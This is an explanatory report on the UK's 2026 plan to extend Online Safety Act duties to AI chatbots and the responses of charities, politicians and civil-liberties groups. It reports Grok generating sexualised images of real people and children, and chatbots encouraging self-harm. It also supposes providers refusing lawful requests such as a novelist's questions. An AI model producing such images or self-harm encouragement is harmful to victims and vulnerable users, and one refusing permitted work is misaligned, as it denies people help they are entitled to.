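# Reactions of AI companies, child-safety groups and civil-liberties advocates to the UK's 2026 plan to regulate AI chatbots

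## What the law covered before February 2026 and what the government proposed

An AI chatbot is a service that uses a generative AI model to converse with a user. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok are the best known. Some companies also offer companion chatbots, designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. Eight in ten UK children use AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

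In February 2026 the UK government under Prime Minister Keir Starmer said it would make every chatbot provider obey part of the Online Safety Act, the 2023 law that requires certain online services to assess and reduce risks to their users. It also said it would ask the public whether to restrict children's use of chatbots. Technology companies, children's charities, civil-liberties organisations and opposition politicians all responded, and they often disagreed about what the existing law did. The Act already covered some chatbots but not others, and in some cases it covered the service but not the pictures the service produced.

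### The services that the Act regulates

The Online Safety Act 2023 became law on 26 October 2023, nearly a year after the release of ChatGPT, but its categories describe older kinds of online service. It defines a user-to-user service as an internet service on which people may encounter content that other users have generated, uploaded or shared there. Social networks, forums and dating apps are the usual examples. A service qualifies if it has a function for sharing content, even if nobody uses that function, and regardless of what proportion of its content is shared. A chatbot with a group chat is therefore a user-to-user service.

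The next category is search services. Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, describes these in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) as services that let people search more than one website or database. The last category is services that publish pornographic images, video or audio. Their main duty is to keep children out by using "highly effective" age assurance. Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age, such as checking an identity document, estimating age from a photograph of the face, or inferring it from behaviour. According to Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services*, a service in several categories must meet the requirements of each.

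A user-to-user or search service, including one run by a foreign company, falls under the Act if it has a significant number of UK users, if it targets the UK market, or if people can use it in the UK and there are reasonable grounds to think it poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

### What the duties require and what a breach can cost

The February plan centred on the illegal content duties, which require a provider to assess and reduce the risk that users encounter content that is criminal under UK law. Ofcom sets them out in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the public record of its case against the social network X. A provider must first assess its risks in writing. It must then take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering "priority" illegal content, which includes child sexual abuse material, terrorism content and intimate images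 shared without consent. It must also reduce the risk that people use the service to commit related offences, limit how long the content stays up, and remove it swiftly once aware of it. Finally, it must give users an easy way to report content and complain. These duties took effect on 17 March 2025.

The Act has separate duties to protect children from content that is harmful but legal. These took effect on 25 July 2025. *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), gives bullying and material that encourages eating disorders as examples of such content. These duties also apply only to services that the Act regulates.

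There is still dispute over what the illegal content duties require, even of ordinary social networks. Damian Collins, a former MP who chaired Parliament's committee on the draft Act, gave evidence in November 2026 to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry, *The Online Safety Act* (2026). He said Ofcom had told the committee that platforms have no obligation to scan proactively for illegal content. Collins thinks the Act does impose one, because it contains a duty to prevent access. The answer would matter a good deal for a private chatbot, because only the user sees what it produces and a system that waits for complaints would catch very little.

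Ofcom can fine a company that breaks the law up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The 10% limit applies once that revenue passes £180 million, as it does for the large AI companies. In the most serious cases of continuing failure, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it in the UK. Ofcom expects to do this rarely, because of the effect on freedom of expression.

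By mid-January 2026, when the duties were less than a year old, Ofcom (2026) had opened investigations into more than 90 platforms and issued six fines. One fine went to an AI "nudification" site, which turns photographs of clothed people into nudes, for lacking robust age checks.

### One image and three chatbots

Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime to use AI to create an intimate image of a real woman without her consent, or to ask for one, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains. Before that date, the law punished only sharing such an image. The crime is the same whichever chatbot produced the image, but the duties of the company behind it varied by chatbot.

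Ofcom says the Act does not regulate a chatbot that connects people with no other users, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time, has no sharing function, and draws its answers only from its own model meets the first two conditions. If it will digitally undress a stranger on request, it may well fail the third, and its provider then has to check users' ages. An age check keeps children off the service but does not protect the woman in the image, which the Act did not cover.

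A chatbot that can search the web is a search service, so its provider has illegal content duties. These duties cover only "search content", which the Act defines as content that people encounter in or through search results. They would not apply to a picture the model generated itself, as Ofcom confirmed in *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026). They would probably apply to a picture the chatbot found on a website and displayed, but this is not certain. Rei-Anderson (2026) points out in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* that the Act defines search results as a response to a search request "made by the user", whereas a chatbot often decides for itself to run a search.

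In the last case, the chatbot is part of a social network. Once other users can come across the picture, it is user-generated content, and the network has to treat it like any other illegal post. Ofcom had told companies this in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), adding that it makes no difference whether someone created the content on the platform or brought it from elsewhere. This was the only one of these cases that the Act covered, because the picture was shared. Like the picture in the private chatbot, a picture that stayed in a one-to-one exchange with the network's chatbot would most likely have fallen outside the Act.

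A chatbot that posts from its own account raises a further complication. In *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, the law firm Taylor Wessing argues that the output of an account controlled by the provider is not user-generated content, whether a person or a machine runs the account. On that view, a network might have to consider its chatbot when it assesses risks but have no clear duty to remove the chatbot's posts.

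In a letter to the Conservative peer Lord Davies, Hanson and Levitt (2026), the two ministers in charge of the bill in the Lords, wrote that the Act had "an uneven application" to generative AI. It covered services that search the web or let users share content, but not those that do neither.

Rei-Anderson, who lectures in law at Edinburgh Napier University, thinks the problem is more fundamental than a loophole. Parliament designed the Act to limit the spread of content, and its risk assessments cover how easily, quickly and widely content may travel. That approach fits a social network better than a conversation between one person and a machine. The Act also refers to a service's "algorithms" without defining the word, so it is unclear whether a language model counts as one.

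The example of the web-search chatbot suggests that Rei-Anderson is right. The Act already covered the chatbot's provider but not the generated image, so extending it to more providers would not have been enough. The government's lawyers seem to have recognised this. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), which accompanied the legislation in March, the UK government asks for power to write "more tailored duties" for chatbots as well as to bring new services under the Act.

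### How Grok exposed the gap

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it as a separate service or on X, which belongs to the same group as xAI. At the start of January 2026, reports spread that people were using the Grok account on X to create and share undressed images of real people and sexualised images of children. Bloomberg's *Musk's X Probed by UK Over Grok's Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026) put the number in the thousands.

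Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. X replied by the deadline. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into whether X had met its duties on illegal content and on the protection of children. Three days later X said it had put measures in place to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this and continued its investigation.

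Ofcom had also written to xAI, which replied on 9 January. On 3 February Ofcom announced that it was unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, for the reasons shown by the example of the private chatbot. It could consider only whether xAI had broken the rule on age checks for pornography, even though it could pursue the social network over the same kind of image from the same company's chatbot.

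Ofcom has used the age-check rule to open a case against Novi, the provider of a companion chatbot, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom probes AI companion chatbot over age checks*. Regulators could also use laws other than the Act. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, began investigating X and xAI on 3 February, and the European Commission had opened an investigation on 26 January. Rei-Anderson cited these other routes as a reason for the government not to hurry.

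The case against X was still open when Ofcom last updated its record on 14 October 2026. By then Ofcom had narrowed the case to the illegal content duties. It had found that some pornography on X remained visible to accounts whose users had not proved their age, and X had fixed this. Ofcom did not connect the fault directly with the Grok reports. It has made no finding on whether X broke the law.

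### The February plan

The government published its plan on 15 February and Starmer presented it the next day to an audience of parents and young people. The press release, the UK government's *PM: "No platform gets a free pass"* (2026), runs together things that ministers undertook to do and things they undertook to ask about. Separated, they look like this:

| Measure | Status in February 2026 | Legal route |
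|---|---|---|
| Illegal content duties for all AI chatbot providers | Promised | Crime and Policing Bill |
| Powers for ministers to act within months of the consultation | Promised | Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill |
| Preservation of a child's online data after the child's death | Promised | Crime and Policing Bill |
| Restrictions on children's use of AI chatbots | Consultation only | New powers, if ministers decide to act |
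| A minimum age for social media, and limits on features such as infinite scrolling | Consultation only | New powers, if ministers decide to act |
| Age limits or other limits on children's use of VPNs | Consultation only | Not specified |
| A change to the digital age of consent | Consultation only | Not specified |
| Ways to stop children sending or receiving nude images | Consultation only | Not specified |

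A VPN, or virtual private network, is software that disguises where a user is connecting from, so people can use it to get around British age checks. The digital age of consent, which was 13 in the UK, is the age at which a child can agree to a company's use of their personal data without a parent's permission.

The government's first promise was weaker than it sounded. In the main text of the release, the government said it would "force all AI chatbot providers" to comply, but in the notes at the end it described an amendment that would *allow* it to require this of chatbots outside the Act. The amendment that ministers tabled on 2 March created a power that the government described as discretionary in its memorandum. It lets a minister amend the Online Safety Act by regulations. This kind of power is known as a Henry VIII power. Chatbot companies gained no new obligations on the day the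 bill passed, and in October 2026 Woodhouse still described the Act's scope in terms of user-to-user and search services.

The amendment, now section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, also left open what a chatbot is. It uses the term "AI service", which covers any internet service that can generate AI content, or has a part that can, however small a share of the service that content makes up. Read literally, this includes a shopping site with an AI assistant or an online word processor that drafts letters. Ministers can exempt kinds of service by regulation, so the law's actual scope will depend on those regulations.

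The second promise was to act quickly on the results of the consultation, without waiting for another Act of Parliament. The law firm CMS describes the resulting amendment as a broad power to make regulations that prevent or restrict children's access to particular internet services. Such regulations would go through the affirmative procedure, which means they would need Parliament's approval in a vote, but Parliament could not amend them.

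The government had announced the consultation on 19 January, before the February plan. It was presented mainly as an inquiry into social media, and chatbots became one of its subjects. Inside Privacy's *UK government launches consultation on children's online experiences* lists new obligations for AI chatbots among the measures on which the government sought views, alongside stronger age assurance and access limits that might differ between teenagers and younger children.

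Some press coverage blurred the line between the two halves of the plan. DW's *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar* (2026), for instance, said that providers would have to prevent "illegal or harmful content", but the government had promised to deal only with the illegal part. Illegal content duties would not cover a companion chatbot that keeps a lonely 13-year-old talking until three in the morning or tells her that her friends do not understand her, because neither is a crime. Any legal limits on such behaviour would have to come from the consultation, and in February the government had not committed to any outcome.

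### The groups that responded

The government's plan most directly affects companies that run chatbots, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Character.AI, along with the trade body that represents the technology industry. A company whose chatbot searches the web already had some duties under the Act, while a company with a purely private chatbot might have had none.

Children's charities are another group, and bereaved parents often campaign with them. The government's press release quotes welcoming statements from the NSPCC, Britain's best-known child-protection charity, and the Molly Rose Foundation, which works to prevent suicide among young people. Because the government chose whom to quote, those statements are a poor guide to what the charities thought of the plan as a whole.

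Civil-liberties and digital-rights organisations, such as Open Rights Group, Big Brother Watch and the American Electronic Frontier Foundation, had criticised the Online Safety Act well before chatbots became an issue. They are concerned about privacy, free expression and the powers of ministers.

The opposition politicians are mainly Conservatives and Liberal Democrats. Crossbench peers in the House of Lords belong to no party, but they can cause a government as much difficulty as the opposition parties can. Baroness Kidron is both a crossbencher and the founder of the children's charity 5Rights Foundation.

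### Timeline, February to December 2026

- 3 February: Ofcom announces that it cannot investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok.
- 15 February: The government publishes the February plan. Starmer presents it the next day.
- 2 March: Ministers table the amendment on AI services.
- March: The consultation on children's online experiences opens.
- 18 March: The House of Lords approves amendments that would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026).
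- 25 March: The Crime and Policing Bill completes its Lords stages. The House of Commons Library (2026) gives 14 April as the date for the Commons to consider the Lords' changes.
- 29 April: Both bills become law, as the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page and Privacy Laws & Business' *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act adopted* record.
- June: The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology publishes a progress statement, *Growing up in the online world* (2026).
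- By 13 July: The government has announced a ban on social media for under-16s, to take effect in spring 2027, according to Techdirt's *Online safety act* page.
- 8 September: Lisa Nandy, the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, announces planned legislation on children and nude images in *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online* (2026).
- 9 September: Andy Burnham, by now Prime Minister, backs the legislation in the UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*.
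- 14 October: Ofcom updates its record of the X investigation, which remains open.
- 3 November: The Lords Communications and Digital Committee hears evidence on how the Online Safety Act is working.
- 24 November: Ofcom publishes its research on chatbot use.
- December: The government plans to lay the legal changes for the under-16 ban before Parliament, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK online safety update* (2026).
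- 31 December: Deadline for the government to report to Parliament on its progress towards the AI regulations, unless it has already laid a draft of them.

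## First statements by children's charities, bereaved families and opposition politicians

The February plan promised to regulate chatbots but left open what to do about children's use of social media. Many of those who responded between 15 and 17 February cared mainly about social media, because Parliament was already arguing over a ban for under-16s. *Proposals to ban social media for children* (Woodhouse, Zayed and Lalic, 2026) records that the House of Lords voted for a ban on 21 January, defeating the government two days after it announced its consultation. Several opposition politicians who seemed to condemn the whole plan in February never mentioned chatbots.

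Everyone who commented in mid-February was responding to a press release, because the government had not yet published a legal text. Some credited the plan with more than it promised. Dame Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, was pleased that the Prime Minister was tackling chatbots, restricting VPNs and limiting infinite scrolling, but he had promised action only on chatbots. The VPN and scrolling measures were subjects for the consultation.

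### What the charities said about chatbots

The government did not quote the charities that had most to say about chatbots. One of them, Samaritans, which runs a helpline for people in distress, had sent ministers a policy brief on the subject a week earlier. Samaritans said that more people were turning to chatbots for help with their mental health, often because of long NHS waits, and that some chatbots gave users information on how to harm themselves or encouraged them to do it. It called the plan a positive first step that would have an effect only if Ofcom was prepared to act.

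Charlotte Aynsley of SWGfL, a charity that promotes the safe use of technology, raised concerns about a different harm in the charity's *No platform gets a free pass*. She pointed to synthetic sexual images and child sexual abuse material that chatbots had already produced. The illegal content duties suit that problem well because much of the material is criminal.

SWGfL and 5Rights Foundation both welcomed the promise, but it would give SWGfL much more of what it wanted. In 5Rights' *UK Government takes aim at manipulative digital design practices*, its head of UK affairs, Colette Collins-Walsh, said chatbots were already causing serious harm to young people and found it reassuring that ministers were closing the loophole. But the charity also said that protection had to go beyond illegal content and cover harms to children more broadly.

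Chris Sherwood, chief executive of the NSPCC, mentioned chatbots only indirectly. In the UK government's press release, he asked for stronger action from "platforms, devices, and AI tools" to stop harmful content at the source. He said much of the plan matched what the NSPCC had been asking for, and that it would protect children far better than a blanket ban if ministers delivered it quickly.

The NSPCC also published its own demands in *Government must stand up to big tech or under 16s social media*. It wanted the law to make companies use technology that stops people creating, sharing or viewing illegal images, including with AI tools, which is close to what the government had promised for chatbots. Its other demands were to keep under-13s off social media and end designs that keep teenagers hooked. The charity also reported that Childline, its helpline for children, had held over 3,300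 counselling sessions about online problems in the previous year. These included inappropriate chatbots, grooming, sexual extortion and bullying, but the NSPCC gave no separate figure for chatbots.

Sherwood was also blunter in the charity's own text, where he said a social media ban would be "better than nothing" if the government failed to act. In the government's release, he warned only that pressure for a ban would grow.

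Andy Burrows, chief executive of the Molly Rose Foundation, was the other charity leader quoted in the government's release. He told parents they could see action against "high-risk" chatbots within months. He called the plan a "welcome downpayment" but said Starmer must go further and commit to a new Online Safety Act. The government therefore included some criticism in its release, but only from people who supported the plan overall.

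Other outlets shortened or misattributed Burrows's statement. Nation.Cymru's *No online platform gets ‘free pass’ when it comes to child safety* (2026) carried only the second half, which made him sound more critical than he was. PC Gamer's *'No platform gets a free pass'* (2026) mistakenly attributed the same passage to Sherwood. This made the NSPCC appear to call for a new Act, which it did not do in either of its February texts.

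On 20 January, another large children's charity, Barnardo's, welcomed the consultation in comments by its chief executive, Lynn Perry (*Under-16s social media ban consultation*, 2026). Her comments came nearly four weeks before the February plan, so they do not count as support for the chatbot duties.

### Why the same charities opposed a social media ban

These charities wanted stricter rules for chatbots but opposed the best-known proposal for tightening those on social media. They had explained why in January, in the Molly Rose Foundation's *Joint statement from children’s and online safety organisations, experts and bereaved families*. The NSPCC, 5Rights, SWGfL and the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes child sexual abuse images online, signed it.

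The accompanying press release, the Molly Rose Foundation's *Children’s and online safety campaigners issue joint statement on social media ban*, listed the signatories as 42 organisations "alongside" academics and bereaved families. On 24 February the Liberal Democrat MP Munira Wilson referred to 42 charities in the Commons (Hansard, 2026). The list of signatories has 42 entries, of which seven are individuals or couples and 35 are organisations, not all of them charities.

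The signatories thought a ban would give parents a false sense of safety, because children would move to other services and the people who threaten them would follow. They also predicted a "cliff-edge" at 16, when teenagers would suddenly meet high-risk platforms, with girls especially exposed to misogyny and sexual abuse. They thought some children, such as gay and neurodiverse teenagers, would lose the friends, support and advice they find on social media.

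The signatories still supported age limits. They said that "personalised" services, including social media, games and AI chatbots, should be closed to children under 13. Above that age, they wanted companies to set minimum ages based on the risks of each service and its features, similar to film and video game ratings, and to enforce them with highly effective age assurance. They were therefore asking for firmer restrictions on chatbots than the government had promised, and for more of the age checks that civil-liberties organisations such as Open Rights Group oppose.

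The signatories said that existing law already barred under-13s from such services and only needed enforcing, but they did not say which law. They may have meant the digital age of consent, though that rule allows an 11-year-old to use a chatbot if their parents agree.

The argument about children moving elsewhere also applies to chatbots. *A new settlement for children's online safety* (2026), a February briefing from the Molly Rose Foundation, pointed out that Australia's ban on social media for under-16s does not cover AI chatbots, Discord or Roblox, where the charity says some of the newest threats to children are appearing. A British ban on the same model could therefore leave a lonely 14-year-old without Instagram but with a companion chatbot. This is plausible, but the foundation had no evidence that Australian children had switched to chatbots, and the Australian ban was only about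 two months old.

### The new Online Safety Act that Burrows wanted

Burrows did not say in his statement what a new Online Safety Act would contain, but his foundation's briefing sets out a plan. It starts with amendments to the existing Act, which the foundation thought Parliament could pass within months. These would introduce minimum ages based on risk, with the highest age ratings for services that have high-risk features, such as live streaming or AI chatbots. A company that wanted younger teenagers as customers would first have to make its product safer. Other amendments would make companies act on all the harms they identify in their risk assessments.

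A new Act would follow, with a general duty of care requiring companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, even if no rule covers that particular harm. The foundation wanted Ofcom to judge companies by their conduct and by the results, on the model of financial regulation. The largest firms and their senior decision-makers would have to volunteer any information a regulator would expect to know. The Independent's *Starmer pledges to act in ‘months not years’ to protect children* (2026) reported a similar call from online-safety campaigners, who wanted technology firms regulated like banks, with senior managers accountable for the safety of their products.

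For chatbots, this would go well beyond the February plan, because a provider would presumably be responsible for conversations that are legal but harm a child.

The foundation also wanted companies to show that their products actively support children's wellbeing before those products could enter the UK market. This is the vaguest part of its plan. Ofcom can test whether a chatbot will produce an abuse image, but it would find it much harder to judge whether a chatbot is "nourishing by design", as the foundation put it.

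With the word "downpayment", Burrows was also asking Labour to keep an earlier promise. In January 2023 Lucy Powell, who later became Labour's deputy leader, said that a Labour government would make a stronger Online Safety Act a top priority.

To show public support, the foundation cited a January 2026 survey of 2,048 UK adults by the polling company Savanta, in which 73% supported new legislation to strengthen regulation and better protect children from online harm. The foundation contrasted this with another organisation's poll, in which 66% supported a ban on social media for under-16s. The comparison shows little because the polls asked different questions and many respondents may well want both measures. Few people would also object to better protection for children when nobody has told them what it involves.

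### Bereaved parents

Ellen Roome's son Jools Sweeney died in 2022, aged 14, and she could not access records of his online activity that might have helped explain his death. The February plan's promise to preserve such data came from her campaign, and the press calls it Jools' Law.

Coast FM's *'No platform gets a free pass,' says PM* (2026) carried the response she had given to Sky News. She said other families would now have access to answers, but that "we must ultimately do more" to stop children dying. She was talking about data and social media companies, so she was not endorsing the chatbot duties. It was also unclear whether her law would cover chatbots, because the government's press release promised to preserve a child's "vital data" in one part and "child social media data" in another. A child's conversations with a private chatbot would fit the first description but probably not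 the second.

Bereaved parents also disagreed about a social media ban. Several signed the January statement against it, including Mariano Janin, the father of Mia, and Ros and Mark Dowey, the parents of Murray. Ian Russell, who chairs the foundation named after his daughter Molly, called bans "the wrong answer to a vital question". However, the Conservative leader met a panel of grieving parents on 24 February, the same day her party pressed for a ban in the Commons.

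### What the opposition meant by inaction

The Conservatives attacked the plan hardest. Laura Trott, the shadow education secretary, dismissed it as "smoke and mirrors" from a government that had "chosen inaction when it comes to stopping under-16s accessing social media". Her complaint was that Labour had no position on banning under-16s from social media, not that ministers were doing nothing about chatbots. The Conservatives (2026) had promised such a ban in January and had already described the consultation as unnecessary delay.

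Lord Nash, the Conservative former minister behind the Lords amendment for a ban, welcomed Jools' Law but called the consultation "delay dressed up as process". He wanted the government to raise the age limit for the most harmful platforms to 16 immediately. In the comments Nation.Cymru reported, neither he nor Trott endorsed or objected to the chatbot duties.

Munira Wilson, the Liberal Democrats' education spokesperson, also accused the government of delay. In the party's *Online child safety consultation* (2026), she called for a firm timetable and film-style age ratings for social media. She said Starmer's approach would limit Parliament's oversight "now and in the future". She did not mention chatbots there either, but ministers would need the powers she was criticising to impose any restrictions on children's use of them.

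The government responded to concerns about both speed and scrutiny. Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, told the BBC that ministers would bring forward proposals before the summer. In the Commons debate on 24 February, the minister Kanishka Narayan promised a debate and a vote in both Houses on any regulations (Hansard, *Online Harm*, 2026). This only partly met Wilson's objection, since she wanted a full bill, which MPs could amend, unlike regulations.

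Wilson had raised chatbots before the plan appeared. On 12 January, during questions about Grok, she listed "AI chatbots that never sleep" among the dangers to children, according to Hansard's *Social Media* (2026). On 24 February she said that her party's age ratings could apply to chatbots and games as well as social media. Kirsty Blackman of the Scottish National Party (SNP) objected that the version the Liberal Democrats had proposed in the Lords covered only user-to-user services. Wilson insisted that it would cover chatbots, but she had no bill to show the House. If Blackman was right, the ratings would not have applied to private chatbots, which the Online Safety Act also failed to cover.

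Wilson also said the January signatories supported an approach like hers. They wanted film-style age ratings but had called social media bans the wrong solution, whereas Wilson presented her scheme as a way to ban harmful social media for under-16s.

### The SNP, the Greens and Reform UK

On 12 January, Blackman had asked Kendall to consider adding chatbot responses to the Act's definition of user-generated content. Kendall offered to meet her but did not take up the idea. The change might not have been enough, because no other users could come across the content in a private chat.

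By 24 February Blackman was glad that the government was consulting but unhappy with how it planned to legislate. Ministers intended to take their new powers through the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, almost none of which applied to Scotland. Scottish MPs had therefore not scrutinised the bill, and the government had still not published the amendment that would extend it to Scotland.

Ellie Chowns of the Green Party defended the consultation in the same debate. She said the Liberal Democrats were rushing and that parents needed to have their say first. Her argument did not include a position on chatbots.

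Reform UK had a more radical policy: repealing the Online Safety Act altogether. The party promised this in July 2025, calling the Act a "dystopian" infringement of free speech, The Independent reported. Its former chairman Zia Yusuf said repeal would be one of the first things a Reform government did. Repeal would undo the February plan and also remove the duties that the Act already imposed on some chatbots.

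## Published objections to age checks and ministerial powers

Open Rights Group shares some of Reform UK's objections to the Online Safety Act but wants Parliament to amend the law, not repeal it. In December 2025, before MPs debated a repeal petition with over 550,000 signatures, *Briefing* (Baker and Killock, 2025) set out the changes the group wanted. In February 2026, the group objected to that month's plan, saying that age limits on chatbots would make adults prove their age to companies that lacked proper rules, and that ministers were taking powers Parliament would hardly be able to check.

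### Why limits on children affect adults

A chatbot provider that has to keep out under-16s must check its users' ages, so adults have to prove their age too. Open Rights Group predicted in *Online harms*, its response to the February plan, that age limits on chatbots, VPNs and infinite scrolling would force millions more people to hand over biometric data such as face scans, which can't be replaced after a leak the way a password can.

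Users have to accept whichever age-checking company the platform picks. The group pointed out that Roblox, Reddit and Discord users submit facial scans to Persona, in which Peter Thiel, co-founder of the surveillance and data analytics firm Palantir, has invested heavily. Thiel's investment is a reason to ask who owns these companies, but it is not evidence that Persona has mishandled anyone's scan.

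Open Rights Group had already written to Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, to complain about the lack of rules. MLex's *Age assurance providers should face compulsory privacy standards, UK groups say* (2025) dates the letter to 12 December 2025, before the February plan. The letter concerns the age checks that social networks, dating apps and other services had introduced under the existing Act, and it does not mention chatbots.

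Open Rights Group's *Sign the open letter to DSIT on regulating age assurance* identifies three gaps. There is no public register of approved age checkers, age checkers have to follow general data protection law but no specific privacy or security standard, and platforms can use companies that nobody has certified. The signatories contrasted this with card payments, where standards are compulsory and the banking industry can shut down a badly managed system. They also feared that criminals would imitate age checks to steal people's documents, and that companies would reuse the data for advertising.

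Over 600 members of the public signed the letter, as did the Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), the trade body for the companies that the letter asks the government to regulate. Its executive director, Iain Corby, told Open Rights Group that the industry already had a code of conduct, audits and certification, but agreed that "more should be done officially too". His members may have a commercial reason to want this, because a compulsory standard would hurt the cheaper, less secure vendors that many platforms choose. Still, the current rules are probably inadequate, since both the industry's critics and its trade body say they are.

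The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA) and some academics disagree about how risky age checks are. In its response to the government's consultation, AVPA (2026) said that companies can check people's ages entirely anonymously, and that its certification scheme makes them demonstrate this. About 400 security and privacy academics had called for a moratorium on age checks until scientists agree on the benefits, harms and technical feasibility. AVPA replied that their arguments rested on false assumptions, according to Biometric Update's *AVPA, academics, advocacy groups trade letters over age assurance tech*.

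AVPA describes what a well-designed system can do, but users will meet systems that fall short of that while certification remains voluntary. In October 2025, for example, Discord said that photographs of up to 70,000 users' identity documents might have leaked. Open Rights Group concluded that companies must also secure their customer support for people who have trouble with a check. If the software mistakes a 25-year-old woman for a 15-year-old and she then has to email someone a picture of her passport, the anonymity of the face scan does little to protect her privacy.

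Open Rights Group also proposed ways to make age checks safer and less common. Its *Regulating Age Verification* (2025) called for minimum legal requirements, compulsory certification and enforcement. Baker and Killock said Parliament should also narrowly define when services must check ages, and that users should be able to choose the method. They wanted one option to be proof of age stored on the user's device, though they worried that this would give Apple and Google more control over the market.

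### Whether the illegal content duties require age checks

The illegal content duties generally would not lead to age checks, though a reader of Open Rights Group's February statement could easily conclude that they would, because it listed them alongside the possible age limits. A sexual image of a child is illegal whoever asks for it, so a provider has to stop its chatbot from producing one for any user and does not need to know the user's age to do that.

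The enacted law supports this reading. The main safety duties that the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers extend to chatbots come from the Online Safety Act's sections on illegal content. Baker and Killock trace the age checks that British users now face on social networks mostly to the duties to protect children and Ofcom's codes of practice on those duties. A platform that relies on keeping children away from risky material must make a reasonable attempt to find out which users are children. Because the fines are large, platforms put age checks around more material than they need to.

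A chatbot that can generate pornography already has to check ages, whatever happens to the February plan. Ministers may also rewrite the Act's definition of a regulated user-to-user service to include chatbots, and services in that category have duties to protect children as well. Regulations drafted that way would probably have to exclude those duties, because ministers can use the power only to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI to commit crimes. But the text does not expressly rule out age checks.

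The illegal content duties could restrict free expression in another way. Baker and Killock complained that a platform may remove a post because it reasonably suspects the post is illegal, and that it faces fines for removing too little but hardly any penalty for removing too much. They were writing about social networks, but a chatbot provider under the same pressure might refuse lawful requests, such as a novelist's questions about a terrorist plot.

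The privacy argument therefore applies mainly to restrictions on children, which in February were only a subject for consultation. By late April, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the Education Secretary, Bridget Phillipson, had said that the government would impose "some form of age or functionality restrictions" on under-16s whatever the outcome of the consultation.

How intrusive the checks were would depend on the method. A chatbot company might infer from account activity that most users are adults, and ask for a document or a face scan only when it was unsure. Open Rights Group was right that the company would have to assess everyone, but not everyone would necessarily have to produce identification. Inference also raises a privacy concern, because the company might have to analyse what people tell its chatbot.

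### The joint statement of May 2026

After both bills had become law, 19 organisations published Open Rights Group's *Joint Statement* (2026). The signatories included Big Brother Watch, Index on Censorship, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Mozilla and the Tor Project, but not Article 19, another free-expression organisation.

The signatories argued that even an age limit on a single feature could force all users who wanted full access to undergo an age check. They thought existing methods were too inaccurate, too intrusive or unavailable to too many people. They also expected age checks to strengthen the companies that run app stores and operating systems, and to divide the web into areas with different age rules. They argued that young people would lose access to information they may not feel safe looking for offline, such as information about family abuse or their sexuality.

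They mentioned video games, VPNs and ordinary websites but not chatbots. Their point about checking all users applies equally to chatbots, but their alternative of tackling business models that depend on collecting data and selling advertising is less suitable. A company that charges a monthly fee for a companion chatbot has a reason to keep a child talking even if it sells no advertisements.

In its own account of the statement, EFF said the measures would force users to "verify their identity simply to access the web". The joint text refers to verifying ages. AVPA bases its case on this distinction, since a system can confirm that somebody is over 16 without learning who they are.

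Some of the signatories, including ExpressVPN, IPVanish, Mullvad and Proton, sell VPNs and so have a commercial interest. Age limits on VPNs would burden them, but age checks elsewhere have brought them customers. Baker and Killock cite Ofcom figures showing that UK VPN use rose from 600,000 people to well over a million after the checks began, then fell to around 900,000.

### How the two powers work

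The other objection was to how ministers would make the new rules. Parliament gave them two powers in April 2026. One concerns illegal AI-generated content and protects people of any age. The other concerns children's access to internet services, and ministers can use it against legal content and features.

Ministers use both powers by making regulations under the affirmative procedure. They lay a draft before Parliament, and each House can debate it and then votes once on the whole text. If both Houses approve it, ministers can make it law. MPs who support a new duty on abuse images but think it exempts too many companies would have to accept the exemption or lose the duty.

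| | Illegal AI content power | Child access power |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | Section 216A of the Online Safety Act, added by the Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Section 214A of the Online Safety Act, added by the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 |
| Purpose | To reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services in priority offences | To protect children from a risk of harm |
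| What ministers may do | Amend any part of the Online Safety Act except the section that defines "harm" | Make any internet service they specify keep children out or limit their access |
| Other Acts of Parliament | No power to amend them | Ministers may amend or repeal them where the new rules make this necessary |
| Whether ministers must use it | No | Yes, in the way they consider appropriate after the consultation |
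| Deadline | A progress report by 31 December 2026, unless a draft is ready | A progress statement within three months, with a timeline for laying draft regulations within a further 12 months |

Ministers could use the illegal AI content power to make chatbot companies follow stricter rules than social networks do. Some of the Act's present duties cover only priority illegal content, but ministers can apply the equivalent chatbot duties to all illegal content. They can also require chatbot companies to report child sexual abuse material, act against fraudulent advertisements and pay fees to Ofcom, and they can let Ofcom investigate and fine those companies. They can set different duties for different kinds of AI service, and give themselves the power to decide, in later regulations, which services are large or risky enough for particular duties.

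Under the child access power in the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026*, ministers choose which services to restrict and for which ages. They could bar under-16s from companion chatbots, or let them use a general chatbot with one of its features switched off. They could also limit how long children use it each day, or block their access at night. Ofcom could enforce the rules with its existing power to issue fines.

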